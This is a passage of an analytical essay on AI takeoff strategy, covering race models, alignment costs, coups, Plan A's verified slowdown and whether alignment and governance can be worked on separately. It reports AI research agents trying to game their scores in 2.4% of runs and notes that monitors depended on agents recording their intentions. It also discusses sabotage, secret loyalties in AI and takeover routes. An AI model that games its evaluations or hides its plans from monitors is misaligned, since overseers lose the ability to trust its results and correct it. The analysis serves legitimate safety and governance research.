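A single breakthrough affects the race differently from a lasting increase in g. If it raises the threshold above both firms, they race up to the new level and then pace again. If they are already too far above the threshold to pause, a breakthrough may raise it close enough that they do. With g = 0.5 and the paper's discount rate of 3, two firms that are level with each other pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.04 units of time. Alignment progress that comes late in a race may therefore be too small to end it.

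The conclusion is weaker if danger builds up gradually above the threshold instead of appearing all at once. Faster safety progress still favours pacing, but Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed. With the same profit figures, this happens if the hazard rises by less than 4 for each unit of distance. Although the firms would lose very little by waiting for safety, racing can persist because it adds very little danger at first.

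Secrecy makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys its system, so either firm can build a lead before the other reacts. At g = 0.5, pacing survives only if deployment comes within about 0.09 units of time. At g = 0.6 the limit is about 0.28, and at g = 0.7 or above pacing survives any delay. Better alignment research can therefore partly replace monitoring between rivals.

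Outside evaluators who report on systems before deployment would shorten the delay. They might also correct false alarms. *Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that a developer that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability. However, this version of the model assumes that undeployed systems are harmless. The research model that gained limited internet access at OpenAI in September 2026 is a counterexample.

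### Work that serves both alignment and capability

Safety and performance have so far competed for the same resources, but some alignment work also improves products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed partly for alignment, helped turn language models into useful assistants such as ChatGPT. Selling such a product gives a company more money to build its next model, so an alignment method can speed up the race even if nobody becomes more willing to take risks.

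Capability research can help safety in a similar way. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a developer that is in a hurry but makes reasonable decisions. If extra usefulness matters less to this developer as its systems improve, capability research makes it willing to devote more to safety. A household that gets a pay rise may spend some of it on a holiday and some on a better lock. For the same reason, a developer uses part of a safety gain to improve performance.

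AI labour is another shared input. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how much alignment research AI agents could do without human direction. They worked at or with Anthropic and used its models. An earlier version had a stronger title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents shared their results and could continue for up to 48 hours.

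The agents' score came from three to five public tests for each failure. They couldn't see the test questions, copy behaviour from a stronger model, or keep a method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Another copy of Claude checked their code before each run. The researchers then measured the best methods on a test the agents didn't know about, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

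Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that methods developed by AI agents reduced all ten alignment failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced human researchers.

Twenty-eight human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans submitted their ideas without testing them, while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 scored attempts. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the value of cheap trial and error than for the agents having better judgment. Chen and colleagues put the cost of each agent at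 about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

Another experiment more closely resembles a takeoff, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The comparison favours Sonnet 5 because it was optimizing for the audit that produced both scores. Sonnet 5 also started with a model that had already received some training on alignment data.

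A monitor found agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score. In others, agents tried to copy the format of a test or disguise a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor often relied on agents writing down what they were doing, which a more deceptive agent might not do.

The study doesn't test the kind of alignment research that worries people most. The failures it covered already had reliable measures, so the agents could always tell whether they were making progress. No such measure exists for a new kind of scheming, or for a failure so rare that nobody has seen it. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable.

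Two of the ten failures, hallucination and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material that the AI reads), also give customers reason to distrust a product, so fixing them would probably increase sales as well as safety. A company could also speed up capability research by running the agents' cycle of proposing, training and scoring on tests of programming ability instead of alignment.

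This labour may speed up capability research more than alignment, as Wei Dai feared. Chen and colleagues warn that some alignment failures may appear only when an AI works for days, so each experiment could take far longer than half an hour. They expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability.

In the model with a safety threshold, a company that divided its AI researchers so as to speed up capabilities and safety work equally would make restraint harder to sustain. If the firms' maximum speed is v instead of 1, the lower cutoff becomes (v − g)(α − β). Suppose AI labour doubles the maximum speed and also doubles safety progress, g, from 0.5 to 1. The lower cutoff then rises from 0.5 to 1, and firms that could have paced at a hazard of 0.6 now race. To keep the cutoff at 0.5, safety progress would have to triple to 1.5.

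## What remains to be governed after one project succeeds

The takeoff can still go badly even if the leading project builds an aligned system, tests it properly and hands further AI development over to it. A rival may build a misaligned system, or the people who control the aligned one may misuse it. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the raw power of superintelligence, which would make dangerous technologies easier to create even if no rogue system escapes. He adds that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

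### Four ways to deal with rivals

The earlier phases of the *AI 2040* roadmap end with handover, and the roadmap sketches four ways the world might then avoid a misaligned superintelligence. Rivals could adopt the leader's alignment method, the leader could stay ahead of them, regulation could stop them, or the leader could stop them by force or sabotage. Which of these are possible depends largely on how much more it takes to build an aligned superintelligence than a misaligned one.

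If the method barely reduces a developer's chance of winning the race, the leader can give it away and expect even rivals that worry little about alignment to use it. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of winning without the method, and considers losing as bad as a catastrophe. If the method cuts its chance of winning to 48%, the rival should adopt it if it thinks winning without the method carries more than a 4% risk of catastrophe. If the method cuts the chance to 20%, the rival should adopt it only if it puts that risk above 60%.

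Every rival also has to adopt it. If each does so independently with 90% probability, the chance that all do is 73% with three rivals and 35% with ten.

If alignment still takes substantial extra resources, then according to the roadmap, rivals in a hard race will refuse to use the method and, with high probability, lose control of their AIs. The leader could try to develop so quickly that no rival's system ever matters, but its own alignment work would still take those extra resources. If it starts four times as capable as a rival whose capability doubles every three months, the rival will reach the leader's starting level in six months.

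| How much alignment slows the leader's growth | Time until the rival catches up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years |
| 25% | 2 years |
| 50% | 1 year |

If capability doubled every week instead, the leader would have less than a tenth as much time in each case. Unless alignment comes to require fewer resources, staying ahead of rivals only gives the leader time to find another way of stopping them.

Governments could bar everyone except the leader from building advanced AI, which would give the leader a monopoly. Or they could require every developer to use the alignment method despite its cost, but somebody would have to enforce that rule abroad as well as at home.

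Finally, the leader could hack its rivals or plant secret loyalties in their AI systems. The roadmap also lists taking over the world, through superhuman persuasion or a military the company builds for itself.

| Route | Alignment cost at which it can work | Power the leader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals adopt the method | Low | Little |
| The leader outruns them | Low to moderate, or high for a short time | A large and growing advantage |
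| Governments bar the rivals | Low or high | A monopoly with state backing |
| Governments make everyone use the method | Low or high | Little, but governments need a lot |
| The leader uses force or sabotage | Low or high, if it acts in time | Enough to disable every rival |

So a high alignment cost usually means somebody needs more power over other developers. The universal requirement is a partial exception, because it gives that power to governments instead of the leading developer. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* itself recommends an agreed delay, which is closer to the universal requirement.

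Which governance work to choose therefore depends on how alignment research turns out. If the alignment method is likely to be cheap, it makes sense to prepare ways of sharing it and checking that developers use it. If it is likely to be expensive, it becomes more urgent to decide who may stop a rival and what would restrain whoever does so afterwards.

### When every owner has an obedient AI

Even if every rival adopts the method, their AIs may serve owners who want to fight one another. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, considers this possibility in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). He thinks disaster is frighteningly likely even if researchers solve the technical problem. His original argument has five steps:

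1. The first AGIs will follow their owners' orders instead of pursuing the good of humanity. People who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everybody else's. Herd also thinks that obedience is easier to build than good values, and lets people correct mistakes.
2. The first owner probably won't stop others from building AGI. If takeoff is fairly slow, its AI will have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then watch for new ones. This could fail or lead to nuclear war. Company leaders may not have the nerve to try, and while a government is more likely to, its attempt is also more likely to escalate.
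3. AGI therefore spreads to more and more owners, and becomes able to improve itself.
4. Eventually, one owner tells an AGI to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, and develop weapons until it can win. The factories could be underground or far from Earth. Whoever does this first probably wins, so each owner has a reason to act before the others.
5. Decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the first to attack is likely to be ruthless. The result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

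Herd notes that the world has survived a similar standoff with nuclear weapons, but with only nine owners. The risk rises quickly with the number of owners. If each owner has a 1% chance of ordering an attack in any year, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one attack within a decade is about 40% with five owners and 60% with nine. With a hundred owners, it is 63% in the first year.

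One commenter saw a contradiction in the argument. If the first attacker wins for good, it must be able to prevent anyone from building a new AGI and displacing it. But then an owner with better motives could have done the same earlier, so stopping other projects can't be as hard as Herd suggests. Herd answered that an attack might succeed but be so bloody that a decent owner would put it off, unlike a ruthless one. This answers the objection, but it makes the outcome depend more on the owners' characters and less on the technology.

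Another commenter doubted that the attacker would have the advantage, since the defenders would have AGIs too, and far more resources. Suppose a hidden attacker starts with 1% of the defenders' resources. If its resources double every month and theirs every two months, it catches up in about 13 months. If both grow at the same rate, it never does. Herd expects the attacker to grow faster because decent owners will be reluctant to turn the Earth or the Moon into a weapons factory. He also thinks physics favours attack, since it is easier to release a lot of energy than to withstand it, but he accepts that the balance is unknown. This is the weakest part of his case, because it needs the attacker to have a large advantage and neither he nor his critics estimated one.

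The owners would also have superhuman advice. If fighting was likely to end in disaster and cooperation offered most of them something better, their AIs could tell them so. A scheme for sharing the enormous gains from AI might make cooperation even more attractive. Herd thought this could keep a small group of owners from fighting, but he wasn't sure that a workable form of cooperation existed. He also doubted that advice or a share of the gains would restrain everybody once teenagers and "other malcontents" had AGI.

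Another commenter agreed that the first owner probably wouldn't stop the others. Sabotaging foreign projects is illegal, AI companies mostly obey the law, and none seemed to be planning it. The United States didn't destroy the Soviet atomic programme before it produced a bomb, although doing so might have preserved the American monopoly. The commenter thought it unreasonable to be more than about 80% confident that the American government would block every rival in time. But they didn't want anyone to try, because an AI that could stop every other project could probably also enforce one country's rule forever. They preferred a treaty that prevented the situation from arising.

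Two days after publishing the post, Herd changed his mind about the second step. He now expected the first group or groups to try to stop AGI from spreading, even at some risk, because the danger seemed so obvious. He also thought humanity could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, but not indefinitely unless somebody found a new way to coordinate.

He now hopes that the first owners will declare a worldwide moratorium on AGI, share the benefits of their own system widely, and use it to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. They would then have the system work out how to give an AI good values, and let an AI with those values act independently before a worse person took control. This plan requires someone strong enough to rule the world who chooses not to, whereas the original concern was that nobody would be strong enough to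 keep the peace.

### When one owner can stop all the others

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* explains how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The people most likely to try are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The AI would need to surpass the best human experts in the skills that matter for a coup, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

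The report identifies three risk factors. Institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the abilities a coup requires.

Successful alignment can increase the risk that someone uses AI to seize or keep power. Even a dictator now needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. Perfectly obedient AIs would do neither, so they would be more useful for this purpose than AIs that often disobeyed.

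The methods for stopping rivals also create the conditions for a coup. Outpacing or banning rivals can give the leader exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Sabotage may be worse, because a company that has learned to plant secret loyalties in a competitor's AI could do the same to its own government's AI. An attempted coup might even let a misaligned AI take control, because the plotters would have to trust their systems with a great deal of power and couldn't ask many people to check them without revealing the plot.

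Whether one powerful owner is safer than several depends on how likely one of the several is to attack and how likely a single owner is to abuse its power, and nobody knows either probability. In the earlier example, five owners had about a 40% chance of an attack within a decade. If an attack and a dictatorship were equally bad, a single dominant owner would be safer as long as its chance of abusing its power over that decade was below 40%. If each of the five had only a 0.1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of an attack within the decade would be about 5%, and few governments or companies can be trusted to have a lower chance of abuse than that.

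Even an owner with good intentions might use superintelligence badly. Stein-Perlman (2021), in *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk*, expects a state, a group of states or a new international organisation to control it. Its members might disagree until a bad default took effect, or give the AI a poorly designed constitution that ruled out better futures. They might leave the decision to voters or experts who didn't understand it, or lose control to a faction. Several powerful owners could each make these mistakes, and could also misread one another's threats or fail to cooperate.

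He sets a very high standard for success. He imagines a utopia that lasts ten billion years on Earth, where almost everyone has a better life than anyone has had so far, but nobody ever uses resources from beyond the solar system. He thinks most of today's leaders would gladly accept this outcome, but he considers it an existential catastrophe because it wastes nearly everything humanity could have achieved. By this standard, he says, it makes little difference whether Google, the United States or North Korea builds superintelligence.

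That conclusion is hard to accept if the goal is only a safe takeoff, because the utopia would count as a success and it would matter enormously whether a totalitarian state got there first. Stein-Perlman has since marked the essay as one he no longer endorses. The essay's more modest point, that an AI that does what its owner wants is only as good as what the owner wants, doesn't depend on the high standard. He also expects the organisations and ideas that are powerful just before an intelligence explosion to determine most of what happens afterwards, which would make it risky to put off governance until alignment has succeeded.

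The AI Futures Project's two scenarios treat concentration of power as a danger comparable to extinction. In their introduction to a 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of both, Rodriguez and Cox explain that *AI 2027* ends in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *AI 2040*, people use the delay to solve alignment, and also to spread power widely and keep the changes reversible.

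Developers can also reduce the danger by deciding which orders their AI will refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an AI instructed both to uphold the US Constitution and to obey the President. Its developers would have to decide how sure the AI must be before it refuses a presidential order that may be unconstitutional. An AI that refused to help with extreme bids for power, including legal ones, would be much less useful to a dictator.

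An AI that can refuse instructions might also resist people trying to correct a mistake in its values. The more dependable a country's courts, elections and military are, the stronger the case for an AI that simply obeys lawful instructions over one that can refuse them. Alignment researchers therefore can't choose the best target for their work without considering governance.

### Which problems can wait for aligned AI

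A simple argument supports postponing everything except alignment. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than people can today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, accepts this argument for some problems. For example, searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI is about to make the search far faster.

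Their test has two main parts. People should prepare now if a problem will arise before AI can help solve it, or if a chance to deal with it will disappear before then. It is also worth working now to get useful AI advice earlier and make sure the people who need it can get it and will use it.

| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, though a few people should develop expertise now |
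| A coup | No | AI may be able to help with one before it can prevent one, and the winners would control later systems |
| Choosing responsible leaders | No | Politicians and chief executives usually stay in post for years |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | No | Countries are setting precedents now |
| Settling other star systems | Partly | An early agreement not to send probes could leave time for AI to help with the rest |

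MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could probably seize power with AI's help before an AI could take over by itself. Helping people who already have money, staff or an army is easier for an AI than defeating everybody alone. If the plotters succeed, they control the later superintelligence, so nobody else can ask it to restore the balance of power.

An agreement to share power may also be possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the winner of the race gets all the world's resources, the United States has an 80% chance of winning and China 20%, and each values a share of those resources at the square root of that share. Racing is then worth 0.80 to the United States and 0.20 to China, while a guaranteed 80/20 split is worth 0.89 and 0.45, so both should sign. Once one of them has won, it has everything, worth 1, and would lose by sharing. They therefore have to make the agreement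 binding before the race ends, which MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge would be very difficult, though AI might help.

Someone who favours waiting could reply that nearly everything on the list can be left until later as long as nobody takes over. People who still governed themselves and had superintelligent advisers could negotiate better treaties, replace bad leaders and reconsider old precedents. This is persuasive for problems that arise late and allow a second attempt, but less so for permanent claims to resources in space or binding commitments that both sides come to regret.

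The reply also works only if "nobody" includes human beings. Someone who worries only about AI takeover might postpone all work on governance, but the reply requires that somebody has prevented coups too. Its plausible form therefore supports two early priorities, preventing takeover by AI and by people.

How much of the work on the remaining problems should wait depends on how likely AI is to help in time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do so much work on a problem that anything people do now becomes worthless, and a 50% chance that it won't help in time. Work done now then has half the expected value it would have if no help were coming. With a 90% chance of timely help, it has a tenth. If the value of extra work on a problem is inversely proportional to the total already done, a problem with a 50% chance of timely help should get half as much effort as an equally important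 one that can't wait, and a problem with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much.

Help from AI might not arrive in time, because AI may become good at engineering long before it is good at law or diplomacy, or because a company may keep its best system to itself. Officials may also be unable to use the best systems. Rules on purchasing and confidential data already keep many British and American civil servants who do sensitive work from using the best models available to the public. Governments can change those rules before anyone solves alignment.

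## When the parts can be worked on separately

Alignment and timing affect each other in many ways, but that alone doesn't mean the people working on them should make every choice together. An alignment researcher who spends a third of the week following treaty negotiations for the sake of joint planning has a third less time for research, and may still understand the negotiations less well than a diplomat would. If separate work makes decisions slightly worse but lets people get much more done, it is the better arrangement.

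Working on the parts separately makes the most sense when the best choice about one barely depends on the other. In the earlier example of a company with a six-month lead, halving the average time needed before handover changed the best pause by only about eleven days, so whoever scheduled the pause needed very little information from the alignment team.

### Two results from outside AI

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and depends on the others only through totals or averages in the long run. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms. The air in each room settles at an even temperature within hours, but the whole building takes several days to even out. Someone studying one room for an afternoon can ignore the others. Over a week,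 they need the average temperature of each of the others, but not how the temperature varies within it.

Simon also gave a reason to divide work up. He imagined two watchmakers who build watches with 1,000 parts, and whose unfinished pieces fall apart whenever the telephone rings. One builds stable units of ten parts, so he loses only the unit in his hands, while the other has to start the whole watch again. If the chance of a call is 1% for each part added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Similarly, a published alignment method keeps most of its value if treaty talks collapse.

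Alignment and timing teams could work separately between major decisions if each needed only a summary from the other, such as how many months of work remain and how sure the researchers are. This is only an analogy, since Simon's paper isn't about takeoffs, and it gets weaker as takeoff speeds up. If the teams exchange summaries every 90 days and AI then makes research ten times faster, they would have to exchange them every nine days to stay equally well informed.

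The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster reached a less encouraging result in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). Suppose the best outcome requires several conditions, and something prevents one of them from holding. Then meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy, and meeting more of them isn't always better than meeting fewer. A common textbook example is a monopoly that pollutes a river. Breaking up a monopoly usually helps because monopolies produce too little. But if nobody can stop the pollution, breaking this one up may do harm, because competing firms would produce more and pollute more.

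Lipsey and Lancaster wrote about markets, but a takeoff could have the same problem. If nobody can control the pace, safer technology may not make the world safer. In the earlier model of two rival states, cutting the risk of the most capable version from 21% to 16% made a disaster about four times as likely, because states that had been waiting went ahead.

According to the theory, partial progress may not help, but it won't necessarily do harm. In 1965 Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston argued that the usual rules can still apply to parts of an economy that don't interact with the part that has failed. So whether people can safely work on alignment alone depends on which links between alignment and timing remain.

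### Alignment that costs almost nothing

If aligned systems were as quick to build as unaligned ones and worked just as well, a developer could align its systems without losing any of its lead. People planning the pace of development wouldn't need to set aside time for alignment, and alignment researchers wouldn't need to worry that a careful developer would lose the race. This could happen if the alignment method were a small change to ordinary training that anyone could copy, or if customers strongly preferred aligned systems.

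Every developer would also have to use the method. This is more plausible if the method costs little, but a developer could still apply it badly or doubt that it's needed.

A method that is cheap to use may still take a long time to discover, just as a vaccine that costs a few dollars a dose can take a decade to develop. Until researchers find a cheap alignment method, the pace of AI development affects whether they find it in time. So this condition separates alignment from the race only after the discovery, and it does not prevent misuse.

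### A lead longer than any plausible delay

The leading project might be so far ahead that no rival could catch up in the time alignment work would realistically take. The leader could then take as long as it needed, and its alignment researchers could ignore the race.

No project seems to have a lead long enough to make finishing first nearly certain. In the exponential example with a mean delay of 12 months, a 99% chance of finishing before the rival requires a lead of about 55 months. Most of the earlier estimates of America's lead over China were between four and eight months. One more month raises the chance of finishing first by about 4.5 percentage points when the lead is seven months, but by less than 0.1 points when it is 55 months. With a seven-month lead, it therefore matters a lot whether diplomats or security staff can gain another month.

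Theft could also end a lead of several years, because a rival that copied the leader's model could catch up overnight. The lead would also give one project exclusive access to the most powerful AI, which would make a coup easier. That project would still have to decide when its system was safe enough to launch. With a long lead, alignment work would no longer depend on rivals' progress, but governing the leading project would matter more.

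### A rule that fixes the pace

Developers could also work on alignment separately if an enforceable rule set the pace for all of them. The rule would stop them from using safety improvements to go faster, and they wouldn't have to cut corners to keep up. In Gan's model, a common rule reduced the danger far more than one laboratory's restraint did.

Such a rule would have to cover nearly all the computing power suitable for advanced AI. Inspectors would have to detect violations quickly, and the penalties would have to outweigh the gains from cheating. The rule would also have to slow improvements in algorithms, or developers could build more powerful systems with the same chips.

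The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a rule of this kind in detail. According to Axios' *First look*, the authors want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI gradually and openly. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a company blog post, summarises the timetable:

1. In 2029, the United States proposes an agreement and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and chip makers declare their purchases and sales, and each country inspects the other's sites. All new training stops, but developers can keep running existing models.
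2. In 2030, development resumes. Companies publish nearly all their research, and dozens of them in many countries catch up with the leaders.
3. By 2035, AI matches the top human experts in every field. Developers stop increasing its capability and work on alignment.
4. In 2040, regulators begin to loosen the limits. People hand more and more institutions over to AI systems they have come to trust, and developers carefully resume work on superintelligence.

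Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains the verification in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Governments would use sales records and searches to find about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to monitored data centres. Both countries would then raise a shared limit on capability.

A government could still run a secret project on hidden chips, but it would have far fewer chips. A reply in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement assumes a secret project with the equivalent of 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. Alexander reports the team's calculation that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

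China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, so that neither country could easily defend them. If the agreement collapsed, each country could destroy the other's new data centres. This option is meant to prevent an overhang if the race resumes.

### How alignment still affects the pace

Plan A doesn't fix the pace completely, because developers need a safety case before they can advance. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer might argue that its system is unable to cause one, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system could cause one but can be trusted not to. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of credible AI advisers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024)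 points out that nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases, and that regulators could use them to check whether AI developers meet safety requirements.

In a worked example by the AI Futures Project that uses illustrative figures, requiring safety cases reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, which removes about 63% of the cumulative hazard. A rule that slowed everyone down but ignored safety evidence would delay a dangerous system without blocking it.

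During the pause at expert level, Plan A's safety cases rely mainly on control. The AIs stay in guarded data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. In the same online discussion, a defender of the plan said that the pause would have to come earlier if control stopped working at a lower level of capability, and would last longer if alignment took more than a couple of years to solve.

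Alignment researchers and chip inspectors could therefore work separately for months at a time, much as Simon's theory suggests. They would have to work together whenever regulators decided whether to raise the limit.

In the scenario, such a dispute begins in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AIs that keep learning while people use them. American regulators worry because safety cases depend on studying a model before its release, and these AIs could acquire new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is fine. The two countries' presidents threaten and yell at each other before agreeing to ban it.

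A critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario thinks its plan has a serious gap. The plan explains how each country could watch and destroy the other's chips, but not how the countries would decide what to allow. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, the critic argues, whereas judging whether an AI project has become dangerous would depend on experts who often disagree. A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thought that research transparency and the ability to destroy each other's chips would still be a significant improvement on the present.

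A loose agreement may be better than none. But without an agreed procedure, weak evidence about alignment makes the agreement less stable, because each government has to guess whether the other is taking an unacceptable risk.

The agreement might also collapse before alignment is finished. Alexander notes that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, and uses examples like this to argue against going too slowly. Suppose the agreement has a constant hazard of collapse of c a year, and alignment is equally likely to succeed at any time, after an average of m years. The chance that alignment comes first is

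1/(1 + cm).

If c is 5%, the chance is 80% when alignment takes five years on average and 50% when it takes 20 years. Under Plan A, developers would no longer race each other, but they would still have a deadline.

### How likely Plan A is, and how safe

Hamamoto also reports the authors' comparison of several plans. In that comparison, Plan D means a race at nearly full speed, which differs from its meaning in Greenblatt's 2025 post.

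| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| C+: American regulation buys time | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company uses some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

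The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the authors. The other estimates come from one of them, Eli Lifland, who isn't confident in the exact figures. If a great future requires avoiding a takeover, his estimates imply that 58% of outcomes without a takeover are great under Plan A, compared with 40% under Plan D. By his estimates, a slower takeoff improves both the chance of alignment and what people do with aligned AI.

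The published odds don't all agree. The authors have elsewhere put the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%, and Lawfare mentions that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. He also puts the chance of a total catastrophe under the plan at about 15%, which is hard to reconcile with the 19% to 30% chance of takeover implied by the individual authors' estimates in Hamamoto's summary. The gap may come from different assumptions about how competently governments would carry out the plan.

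The value of campaigning for Plan A depends on how good alignment methods are. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A adds 0.47 points to the chance of avoiding takeover. If better alignment methods raised that chance under Plan D from 25% to 50% and left Plan A unchanged, the same shift would add only 0.22 points.

### Whether governments could carry it out

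Plan A assumes unusual political competence. Alexander says that in the scenario America "makes only good choices", while other countries follow their own interests. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that it also assumes American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. They thought a government that feared AI companies might take them over instead, which is easier to explain to voters than an inspection agreement with China.

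Another commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He imagined an American regulator with 200 staff trying to judge a subtle change in an Indian company's algorithm while also answering complaints about bias and an ocean data centre's effect on fish. Other companies would have copied the change by the time world leaders agreed on a response. He preferred to dismantle the chip supply chain, because he thought governments were better at controlling physical objects. One author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project would matter more in a world with few chips.

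The scenario's appendix describes regulators who defer to companies or approve safety cases while underestimating the risks. Verification can show how many chips a company is using, but someone also has to read the safety case and be willing to reject it.

Kokotajlo told Axios that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even if the audience probably won't listen. Alexander adds that the plan can serve as a minimum standard for politicians' own proposals. Both are good reasons to publish an ambitious plan, but they don't show that governments should adopt whichever parts of it they can.

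The theory of second best matters here. Under Plan A, companies publish their research, which helps outsiders notice dangerous methods. If governments required publication without limiting the pace of AI development, it could also help foreign rivals catch up, leaving the leader less time for alignment. Openness looked better in Gan's model, but only if every laboratory published immediately. Plan A's authors warn that another of their plans, sabotaging Chinese AI to gain time for safety, could easily turn into sabotage without the slowdown.

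In August, the team suggested that it might be better to start with American regulation and expand it into an international agreement. They argued, as the alignment roadmap does, that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. A partial version of Plan A could then help even before China signs, if Chinese progress depends on copying American companies.

### Small contributions

Most people don't choose the pace of a takeoff or the whole alignment budget. They add a little to one part, and this makes separate work much easier to justify. Let a be the chance that alignment succeeds and g the chance that an aligned takeoff ends safely. If one effort raises a by x and another raises g by y, the chance of success rises by

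gx + ay + xy.

Only the last term depends on both efforts. If a is 0.5, g is 0.6 and each effort raises its own factor by 0.01, the total gain is 0.0111, and the last term is less than 1% of it. If each effort raises its factor by 0.3, the gain is 0.42 and the last term is 21% of it. Two researchers making small contributions can therefore ignore each other's plans more safely than two governments making large ones.

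People working on one part still need a rough idea of how the other is going, because g determines how much alignment work is worth. This matters less when people are specialised. Suppose a researcher could raise a by 0.01 or, by moving into governance, raise g by 0.004. Moving would be better only if a was more than 2.5 times g, so the researcher can be quite wrong about a and g and still make the right choice.

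This condition seems more realistic than the other three, but it holds only if small contributions are useful by themselves. When everybody knows the exact gap between the alignment delay and the lead, closing only part of it achieves nothing, as in the earlier example of complements. If the gap is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months, each month closed adds about 8.3 percentage points to the chance of success, whether through faster alignment or a longer lead. Uncertainty about the gap can therefore make it more worthwhile to work on the parts separately.

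Each contribution also has to help rather than harm. A researcher whose alignment method makes AI much more profitable may speed up the race, and thousands of colleagues doing the same could speed it up a great deal. The argument also doesn't apply to a chief executive deciding whether to pause for six months, because that one decision could greatly change both a and g.
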